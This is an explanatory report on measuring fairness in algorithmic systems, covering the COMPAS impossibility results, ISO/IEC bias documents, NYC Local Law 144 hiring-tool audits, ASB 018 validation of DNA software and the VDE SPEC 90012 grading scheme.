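| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of flagged people reoffend in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

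An engineer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure worse. One way is to raise group B's rate to 30% by flagging another 120 people who will not reoffend, but then only half of the people flagged in group B would reoffend. Another way is to lower group A's rate to 13% while keeping PPV at 0.7, but then the tool would miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%.

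In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, this difference would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual rate was 1.9 times as high, because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%). The difference in base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable if the rating was to mean the same for both groups, but it did not fully determine the size of the imbalance.

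If PPV were 1 in both groups, the tool would never wrongly flag anyone, and both false positive rates would be zero. This would avoid the conflict implied by the identity, but predictions of human behaviour are never that accurate.

A second proof covers scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

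- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a given probability, that proportion should turn out to be positive cases (here, reoffenders).
- **Balance for the positive class.** Positive cases should have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Negative cases should have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if every case can be predicted perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, giving everybody the same score would meet all three, but the score would be useless for telling people apart. They also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three only when the situation is close to one of those exceptions.

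The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimates would not remove the conflict. The same conflict arises outside criminal justice, for example in medical tests for diseases that are more common in one group than another. A standard that required all of these measures would be impossible to meet in most such cases, so its drafters would have to choose among them or leave the choice to someone else.

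### What the ISO/IEC documents list and require

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats objects, people or groups. Bias in this sense can be harmless. A self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants is biased, but this harms nobody if the car avoids both equally well. The document uses "unfairness" for harmful effects on people. It describes fairness as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination, but it leaves open what makes discrimination unjust.

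The measurement clause of ISO/IEC (2021) gives formulas for demographic parity and three measures based on error rates. "Predictive equality", which is different from predictive parity, means equal false positive rates. "Equality of opportunity" means equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates. "Equalized odds" requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal. The clause also names two alternatives, minimax fairness and Pareto fairness, without formulas.

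The document has no separate heading for predictive parity or calibration. Anyone who took its four formulas as a complete list would test COMPAS against ProPublica's fairness measures but not Northpointe's. Predictive parity is still easy to calculate from the table of correct and incorrect predictions that the document recommends.

TR 24027 calls choosing the right measures for a given context the main remaining challenge, and acknowledges that no measure corresponds exactly to the broad idea of fairness. It suggests that developers fix their objectives before testing, justify the measures they select, and set a margin, "delta", within which the groups' results may differ. A system can count as sufficiently fair if the difference is within a "sufficiently small delta", but TR 24027 gives no number. These steps are optional because the document is a Technical Report. The clause on measurement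 doesn't mention that the measures can conflict when groups have different base rates, although an earlier clause mentions analysing trade-offs between criteria.

The later document does contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is a Technical Specification, and ISO/IEC published it in October 2024. Under the final draft, on which national bodies voted that summer, an organisation has to:

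- set tolerances for "functional correctness", meaning how far the system gives correct results, before evaluating the system
- justify its acceptance criteria in writing and make them testable, with numbers where they concern the system's outputs
- compare results between groups, including groups at risk of unwanted bias, and document why it chose its measures
- tell relevant stakeholders where correctness differs between groups, and explain the difference

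The draft refers readers back to TR 24027 for the fairness measures and doesn't state which to use or how large a difference is acceptable. It mentions limits on false positive or false negative rates only as an example of what stakeholders could specify. The organisation must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates, though the wording doesn't require them to be satisfied.

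These are process requirements, and an auditor can check most of them, such as whether the company set a tolerance before the test and recorded a reason for its choice of measure. But suppose two companies sell the same COMPAS-like tool. One chooses equal false positive rates, finds that the tool exceeds its tolerance and withdraws it, while the other chooses predictive parity, finds that the tool passes and keeps selling it. Both companies could meet the requirements, so a buyer could not tell from conformity whether the tool was fair by either measure.

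### Choosing the flattering measure

When measures conflict, a maker can abuse this freedom by calculating all of them and publishing the one on which its system does best. In *It's complicated*, a study of fairness measures and EU law, Meding (2025) gives two names for this practice, "d-hacking" and "fairness hacking". A brochure for COMPAS, for example, could truthfully report that 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, but leave out the false positive rates.

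The choice of which groups to compare also leaves room for judgement. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. COMPAS would therefore have looked unfair by Northpointe's own measure if the dispute had been about sex instead of race. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A tool can also look fair to women and to Black people when each group is assessed separately, but still treat Black women worse than anyone else, a possibility that ISO/IEC raises in TR 24027.

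TS 12791 offers some protection. It requires makers to disclose differences in correctness and to set tolerances in advance, so they can't adjust the tolerances once they know the results. But while the draft requires a written reason for the choice of measures, it doesn't clearly require the maker to write it before seeing the results. Disclosure goes to "relevant stakeholders", which need not include the public. The draft mentions using several measures together to avoid gaming, but only as one of many techniques a developer can apply.

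An independent assessor could fill some of these gaps by asking for the missing figures, but under the EU's AI Act the maker will often assess its own system. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, describes self-assessment as the primary route under the Act for AI systems that affect fundamental rights, with outside oversight in some cases. The company that chooses the fairness measure may then also judge whether that choice was reasonable.

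### Fairness measures and EU non-discrimination law

European law prohibits discrimination but doesn't define it by a formula, so it doesn't determine which fairness measure to use. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, and it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination involves a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim through appropriate means.

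None of the five fairness measures accounts for that defence. Two lenders might get the same score for demographic parity even though one rejects minority applicants because of their debts and the other because of their postcodes. A court could accept the first lender's reason and reject the second's. Meding stresses that courts weigh fundamental rights case by case and that these rights can't be quantified. Passing a fairness test can therefore be evidence in a lender's favour, but it doesn't establish that the lender acted lawfully.

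The choice of measure can also create a legal problem. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* separates measures that preserve existing bias from measures that transform it. Equal error rates are bias-preserving because they are calculated against recorded outcomes, which are assumed to be correct. If past discrimination shaped those outcomes, a system can have equal error rates and still perpetuate the discrimination. Using such a measure for decisions about individuals can create an apparent case of discrimination, which the organisation would have to justify. The paper recommends bias-transforming measures where the aim is substantive equality. The usual example is demographic parity, which does not depend on recorded outcomes. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Chouldechova's view that demographic parity makes little sense for predicting reoffending, and it would be most demanding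 for developers where base rates differ most.

Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), staff at the French financial supervisor, the ACPR, examine the same problem for banks and insurers in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper that does not state the supervisor's official position. They distinguish a disparity between groups from discrimination, which requires a judgement about norms and context. They sort the measures into three families, each reflecting a different view of what fairness is: independence (equal outcomes), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (equally reliable decisions). They regard the older approach of deleting sensitive variables as largely obsolete, since AI models can reconstruct that information from the remaining data.

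In workshops that the ACPR held in 2025, firms wanted the authorities to clarify how to apply the fairness rules. Chhun and colleagues offer firms reference points for choosing measures and thresholds, but say these choices "cannot be entirely standardised". Part of the difficulty is that different laws emphasise different risks. Financial customer-protection rules often protect people by stopping a bank from lending to them, so a bank that focuses on these rules will worry about loans it should have refused. The AI Act places more emphasis on the risk of exclusion, which directs the bank's attention to loans it should have granted.

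Meding expects the coming European standards to clarify some of the Act's provisions on high-risk systems. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is the obvious place to do this.

### Whether a fair score makes a fair decision

Even if a maker picks one measure, meets it and publishes everything, critics can still object that the resulting decisions are unjust. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and there are several ways in which a tool can meet a statistical measure and still be unfair.

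The data may contain an error that comparing groups cannot reveal. COMPAS predicts new arrests, because nobody has a record of every offence. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will be too high, and every measure that uses recorded reoffending will contain the same error. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who studied another risk score and similarly warned that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

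A system can also satisfy a fairness measure by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In the invented example, flagging 120 more harmless people in group B equalises the false positive rates without helping anyone in group A. It's hard to see why those 120 people would consider this fair.

Other wrongs concern how a system treats an individual. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an attempt to infer parts of the secret COMPAS formula and suggests that the scores may often be miscalculated. Someone who spends extra time in prison because of a data-entry mistake has a serious complaint even if such mistakes are equally common in every group. If the formula is secret, he may never discover the mistake.

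The objection can be stated more generally using Fair Equality of Chances, a principle from political philosophy that *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* applies. To apply it to a measure, one must specify what harm or benefit is at stake, which differences between people are morally arbitrary, and which can justify unequal treatment. Equal false positive rates treat race as arbitrary and later behaviour as a justification, so two people who will not reoffend should face the same risk of being flagged, whatever their race. Demographic parity treats no difference between people as a justification. Both are moral positions that someone has to defend, and neither addresses whether a court may detain people for things they haven't yet done.

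Few defenders of fairness measures claim that they settle such matters. Their practical replies concern how to choose a measure well.

One option is to choose the fairness measure according to the harm. If a higher-risk rating keeps people in jail, the worst error for a defendant is a false positive, so the tool should have equal false positive rates across groups. Chouldechova shows that, under a simple policy that adds a fixed penalty for a higher-risk rating, the average gap in punishment between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend equals the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a hypothetical penalty of two years, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average. If the rating instead led to extra help, as with a score that US federal probation officers use to reduce reoffending, false negatives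 would do the most harm, because people who would reoffend would miss out on that help.

This reply is the most persuasive because it links the measure to what happens to people. But it requires first deciding whose harm counts. False negatives can harm future victims, and Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. A committee that agreed on the principle of avoiding the worst harm could easily disagree about those estimates.

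Another reply is to report several measures. This is the best protection against a maker that hides bad results, and it takes little extra work, since a tester can calculate every measure in the table except calibration from the same four counts for each group. But readers must still decide which measure matters. Reporting several measures also makes false alarms more likely, because a tester who compares many measures across many small groups will find some large differences by chance. Chhun and colleagues therefore advise firms to estimate the uncertainty around each measure, for instance with confidence intervals.

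The last reply, and the one closest to TS 12791, is to let organisations choose but make them justify the choice in writing. Chhun and colleagues want the trade-offs made explicit, and they want the whole institution, not just its modelling team, to take responsibility for them. A regulator, a court or a rejected applicant can challenge a written justification. An auditor can verify that it exists, that it names a harm and that someone with authority signed it. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether the justification is good, for the same reasons that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS.

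## Two audit rules in practice: hiring tools and DNA software

Under ISO/IEC's 2024 document on unwanted bias, a company chooses its own fairness measure and justifies the choice in writing. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, instead prescribes one formula for employers that use hiring software and requires an independent auditor to apply it every year. ASB 018, a US standard for DNA software, is closer to the ISO/IEC document because it lists the topics that a forensic laboratory has to cover in its tests but leaves most of the details to the laboratory. Researchers have compared Local Law 144 and ASB 018 with the audits that employers and laboratories published.

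### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. Such tools score CVs, rank applicants or recommend whom to interview. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars people from auditing a hiring tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor. The audit has to compare applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

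Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

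### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

If a tool selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 60 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. The ratio for men is 1, as it always is for the group with the highest rate. Like demographic parity, the impact ratio does not account for differences in qualifications.

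Now suppose only ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects three men and two women. The ratio is again 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. If every applicant had the same 25% chance, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 80% of the time. With 200 applicants in each group, that figure would fall to about 2%. The city's rule does not require auditors to report how easily chance could produce a ratio.

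Even the department's own examples include small groups. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, and two of the four score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If three had scored above it, the ratio would have been 1.

The rule allows auditors to omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and still report the group's size and rate. The four women make up 2.4%, so the auditor has to report their ratio. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 people, easily enough for a reliable estimate. A minimum number of people would have been a better cut-off than a percentage.

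Many tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

An earlier version of the rule compared the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither method reliably detects bias, because both can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Their employer, Holistic AI, carries out these audits. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. But men have 18 of the top 20 scores, and the employer interviews only the top 20. The selection rates are then 18% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.11. The rule for scoring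 tools would not require an auditor to report this.

### The missing pass mark and the four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it commissions the audit, publishes the results and notifies candidates. The department has confirmed that the law requires no action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

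An older federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, does set a threshold. US agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Both invented ratios of 0.67 fall below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 80% does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify its criterion as relevant to the job, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued.

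*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting incentive to withhold unfavourable audits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 obeys the city's law but gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use against it. If it withholds the audit, it risks a city fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The paper puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer could reasonably advise the employer not to publish.

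### Employers decide whether the law applies

An employer can also conclude that the law does not cover its tool. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

If a company gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and a work sample 30%, the law applies. Another company might use the same software but weight the score at 30% and the other two criteria at 35% each. Unless the score can overrule the other criteria, the law does not apply to that company, and its applicants are scored without an audit. Outsiders usually cannot see the weights.

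Wright and colleagues tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

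These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email or hidden an unfavourable audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they don't know whether the law applies to the employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

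Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. The evidence suggests that employers publish selectively, but it can't establish how common this is.

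### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, used a longer search and found more reports. It collected 44, covering 116 audits, that organisations had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

This is less at odds with the earlier finding than it seems. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations), and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

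An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the city's definition, which always divides by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had different ideas about which groups could serve as the comparison. Even a simple formula in a legal text therefore doesn't ensure that different auditors calculate the same thing.

The choice of data left more room for judgement. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, which they may pool from several employers. If there are too few records, they may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how its tool treats real people. In pooled audits, a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer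 that posted the report. Some reports posted by different companies appeared to contain results from the same analysis.

Missing information about applicants matters too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *n* known members of the group applied, *s* of them were successful, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate must lie between two limits:

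s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would fall to 21.6% and the ratio to 0.72. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.39. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Under either assumption, some tools that appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule may not.

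The rule also does not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how much access the auditor should have to the algorithm, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Some auditors do more than the law requires. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), who have conducted audits under the law, add criteria for governance and risk assessment because they consider calculations alone insufficient. Two reports can therefore both be called a "bias audit" when one contains only a few ratios and the other also reviews how the company manages the tool.

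### How the city enforced the law

The city relies on complaints to enforce the law. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative and gives job seekers no right to sue under it. But applicants who find no audit cannot tell whether they have grounds for a complaint.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and found inaccurate compliance reviews. According to figures from the review in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, the department had received two complaints, and staff correctly routed only three of 12 test calls. The post also reports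 that the department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17.

If those figures are right, two public bodies reached very different conclusions about whether companies had met requirements that look easy to check. The city's staff may have looked less carefully, so the wording of the law may not be the problem. Even a clear criterion gives consistent results only if the people applying it know what to look for and have time to check.

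Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that conduct the audits the law requires. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Both firms advise or audit employers, so they have a commercial interest in employers taking the law seriously.

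### How laboratories test DNA software

A DNA sample from a crime scene often contains material from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly the sample points to a particular suspect. An analyst enters the sample's profile, the suspect's profile and some estimates, the most important being how many people contributed to the sample. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and one below 1 counts against it. Laboratories have used STRmix, one of the two leading programs, in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

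Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must test it on samples whose contributors it knows. This internal validation is supposed to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle, for instance mixtures of up to four people with a certain amount of DNA. Some US courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence, so what compliance means matters a lot to defendants.

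ASB 018 is one of those standards. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published it in 2020, and the American National Standards Institute approved it. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five validation reports on STRmix, the only reports on such software that they found in a public repository. Two came from New York City's laboratory, and one each came from laboratories in Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland.

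The researchers extracted every "shall" statement on internal validation and looked in each report for passages that could satisfy it. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most lenient reading. For example, ASB 018 requires "sufficient studies" of variability, and they accepted any test with at least two samples that captured one source of variation. They then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared these goals with what the laboratories had done.

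All five reports could pass as compliant even though they fell short of the goals. Three dated from before 2020, so on this reading those laboratories could have satisfied the standard without changing anything.

Because the study uses a lenient reading of the standard, it shows what the text permits, but an accreditation body might demand more. Only the Maryland report included a claim of compliance with ASB 018. Five reports are also a small sample, given that 91 US laboratories use STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them close knowledge of it but also a professional stake in the debate.

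### Where the validation reports fell short

The standard was apparently meant to make laboratories test the analyst and the software together. Palm Beach and Maryland instead measured the software's errors after giving it the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in real cases. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated that number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these errors produced results that wrongly counted against a true contributor's presence in the mixture. The New York report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain unintuitive results, but the laboratory had not tested this.

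The laboratories also failed to state in advance how well the software had to perform. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". All the reports said that the ratio for true contributors should be "high". ISO/IEC's drafting rules forbid this kind of wording, such as a requirement that a part be "sufficiently strong".

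Some tests were narrow. ASB 018 allows laboratories to check the software's accuracy on simple two-person mixtures, but all five checked it only on single-person samples, which are among the easiest. Maryland used one four-person mixture to test whether repeated runs give similar results, and New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. Neither explained why its number of samples was enough. Palm Beach and New York did not design tests for mixtures of relatives, although relatives share more DNA and are more likely to produce false positives.

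The most serious gap is that none of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any type of sample. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's advised analysts to be cautious. Some laboratories decided to report weak results, such as ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. That helps with weak false positives, but a laboratory could still present a false positive with a ratio of 50,000 in court.

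Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of ASB 018. The table gives the main examples.

| Wording of the standard | What it leaves open | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Studies shall "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | How well the software has to perform | No laboratory clearly defined acceptable performance |
| Studies shall "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Whether to measure how such mistakes affect error rates | Two laboratories measured errors using the true number |
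| Samples shall represent the cases the laboratory intends to analyse | Whether the laboratory has to say which cases those are | No laboratory did |
| The laboratory shall perform "sufficient studies" | How many samples are enough | Numbers varied widely, without explanation |
| Validation determines the system's "limitations" | What a limitation is, and whether to state any | No laboratory restricted use by type of sample |
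| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | Whether the developer may do the work | Colorado's developer submitted the summary and data |

Splitting related duties into separate requirements made the problem worse. One clause requires tests of performance and another requires tests of the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how often the software is wrong when the analyst's inputs are wrong, which is what a court would want to know. It can measure errors under ideal inputs and then, in a separate experiment, change an input to see whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls.

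### What the two rules left to the audited party

Local Law 144 specifies the calculation precisely but lets employers judge whether they have to do it. ASB 018 requires a laboratory to validate the software before using it in casework, though the laboratory has wide freedom in designing the tests. Neither rule sets a minimum level of performance for the tool.

| | Local Law 144 | ASB 018 |
|---|---|---|
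| What the rule fixes | The formula, the groups, a yearly audit, an independent auditor, publication | The duty to validate before use, and the topics to cover |
| What the audited party decides | In practice, whether the law applies, which auditor to hire, and what to do about the results | Acceptable performance, number of samples, limits on use |
| Who can object | The city, mainly after a complaint | Accreditation bodies, and courts when someone challenges the evidence |

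The two rules also differ on independence. New York excludes auditors with ties to the vendor, whereas a forensic laboratory tests software it wants to use, sometimes with the developer's help. But an outside tester would not have fixed ASB 018's vague verbs, since anyone can "consider" a problem without measuring it. Independence also did not stop the New York auditors' clients from keeping reports unpublished.

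The proposed changes respond to these weaknesses. Wright and colleagues would extend the New York law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This is the most important change, because once outsiders knew that an employer used such a system, they could treat a missing audit as a violation. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, which would make it harder to commission an audit and then withhold it. They also want the agency to keep all audits in one public place, and they want auditors to calculate how missing data could change the results and to use the cut-offs that employers actually apply.

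Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an "arbitrary and blunt" one. A minimum would give the audit consequences, but on its own it would give employers another reason to hide bad results. They note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for employers that publish honestly. Such protection would make publishing less risky, but a generous version could also shield an employer that keeps using a discriminatory tool. Lawmakers would have to decide how long the protection lasts and whether the employer must fix the problem.

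For DNA software, Jin and colleagues want standards to name who must do each task, set minimum activities and spell out the intermediate steps, rather than set a universal threshold. Under such a standard, a laboratory would have to state which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it considers acceptable, in terms that a test could prove wrong. It could still choose a lenient limit, such as declaring in advance that 16% false negatives are acceptable. But a defence lawyer could challenge that number in court more easily than the word "high".

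Jin and colleagues also recommend involving people from outside the laboratories in drafting standards, including defence lawyers. ASB 018 refers to giving a laboratory's "customers" confidence in the evidence, which they take to mean those who pay for the tests, such as prosecutors. A defendant doesn't pay for the test but may go to prison because of a false positive. Laboratories also have a practical reason to resist strict limits, because each limit reduces the number of cases in which they can use the software.

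## VDE SPEC 90012: grading a system against several values

VDE SPEC 90012, a German specification from April 2022, grades AI products on several values. An assessor gives a product separate grades from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VDE (2022), Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, modelled the scale on the energy labels of household appliances. By comparison, Local Law 144 covers one kind of bias in hiring tools, and ASB 018 covers one kind of forensic software. A buyer couldn't learn from either whether a product protects personal data or whether anyone can explain its outputs.

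A VDE SPEC needs less agreement than an ordinary standard because the consortium that writes it need not include everyone with an interest. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) lists 17 experts who worked on VDE SPEC 90012, nine of them from BASF, Siemens or SAP. VDE published no draft beforehand. The specification sets no minimum grades and leaves companies, users and governments to choose their own.

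### From a value to an observable

The grades are based on the VCIO model, which stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. It comes from the 2020 report *From Principles to Practice* by the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary group of researchers and practitioners led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what fulfils or violates it. Indicators are questions that provide evidence about a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

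The specification divides transparency into four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. Intelligibility has four indicators, one of which is the degree of explainability the maker provides. The table paraphrases the seven observables for that indicator.

| Grade | What the assessor has to find |
|---|---|
| A | An interface gives details of the system and its decisions, and a person can follow the whole logic behind every possible output |
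| B | An interface gives the same details, and a person can understand the reasons for a single output |
| C | An interface shows the most relevant inputs and roughly how they interact |
| D | Explanations are available, but only experts can use them, after the fact |
| E | Experts first have to adapt the method of explanation to the particular model |
| F | The model is understandable only in theory |
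| G | Nobody knows a way to interpret the system |

An assessor can work through this list, but nothing in it requires a test of whether the explanations are accurate.

The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that nobody can deduce the lower levels of the model from the value at the top. In its example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it all want good water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for the drinkers than for the fish. Measuring the phosphate more precisely would not settle whose criterion should count.

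Some indicators leave assessors little room to disagree. One grades the share of renewable energy in the data centres a developer uses, with at least 80% earning a C and at least 60% a D. An assessor could determine the grade from energy records. An indicator for human oversight is much vaguer, since the system gets an A if its intended user understands its actions with no effort and a B if this takes "little effort".

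Many indicators also reward what the maker did, whatever the result. To get an A for its fairness metrics, a maker must have several metrics that match its own definition of fairness, develop them with the people affected, and make them public. It does not need a good result on any of them, so the maker of a tool like COMPAS could get an A however unequal the tool's false positive rates were.

The 2020 report had tried to grade results. In its illustration, the best answer on bias in training data was that the maker had ensured demographic parity, equalised odds and equality of opportunity. No useful tool can achieve this when base rates differ. If *p* is a group's base rate, TPR the share of reoffenders a tool flags and FPR the share of other people it flags, then:

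share of the group flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. When *p* differs, the shares flagged can then be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the tool flags reoffenders no more often than non-reoffenders. The tables were presented as work in progress, and the 2022 specification dropped this demand.

### How the grades are formed

Each letter has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the indicators within a criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. The assessor then averages the criteria within a value in the same way, giving each criterion equal weight.

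An anchor indicator can decide a criterion's grade on its own. A negative anchor indicator is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor indicator is a sufficient condition. For example, if a maker can justify claiming that its data set contains no personal data, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A whatever the other answers are. Assessors leave out indicators that do not apply. If a product contains several models or data sets with different grades on an indicator, the lowest grade counts.

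The rounding rule is unclear. Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round to "the next integer", and their worked example turns 0.5 into 1. This could mean rounding to the nearest integer, with halves going up, or always rounding up. Three As and a B average 0.25, so one assessor could report an A and another a B from identical answers.

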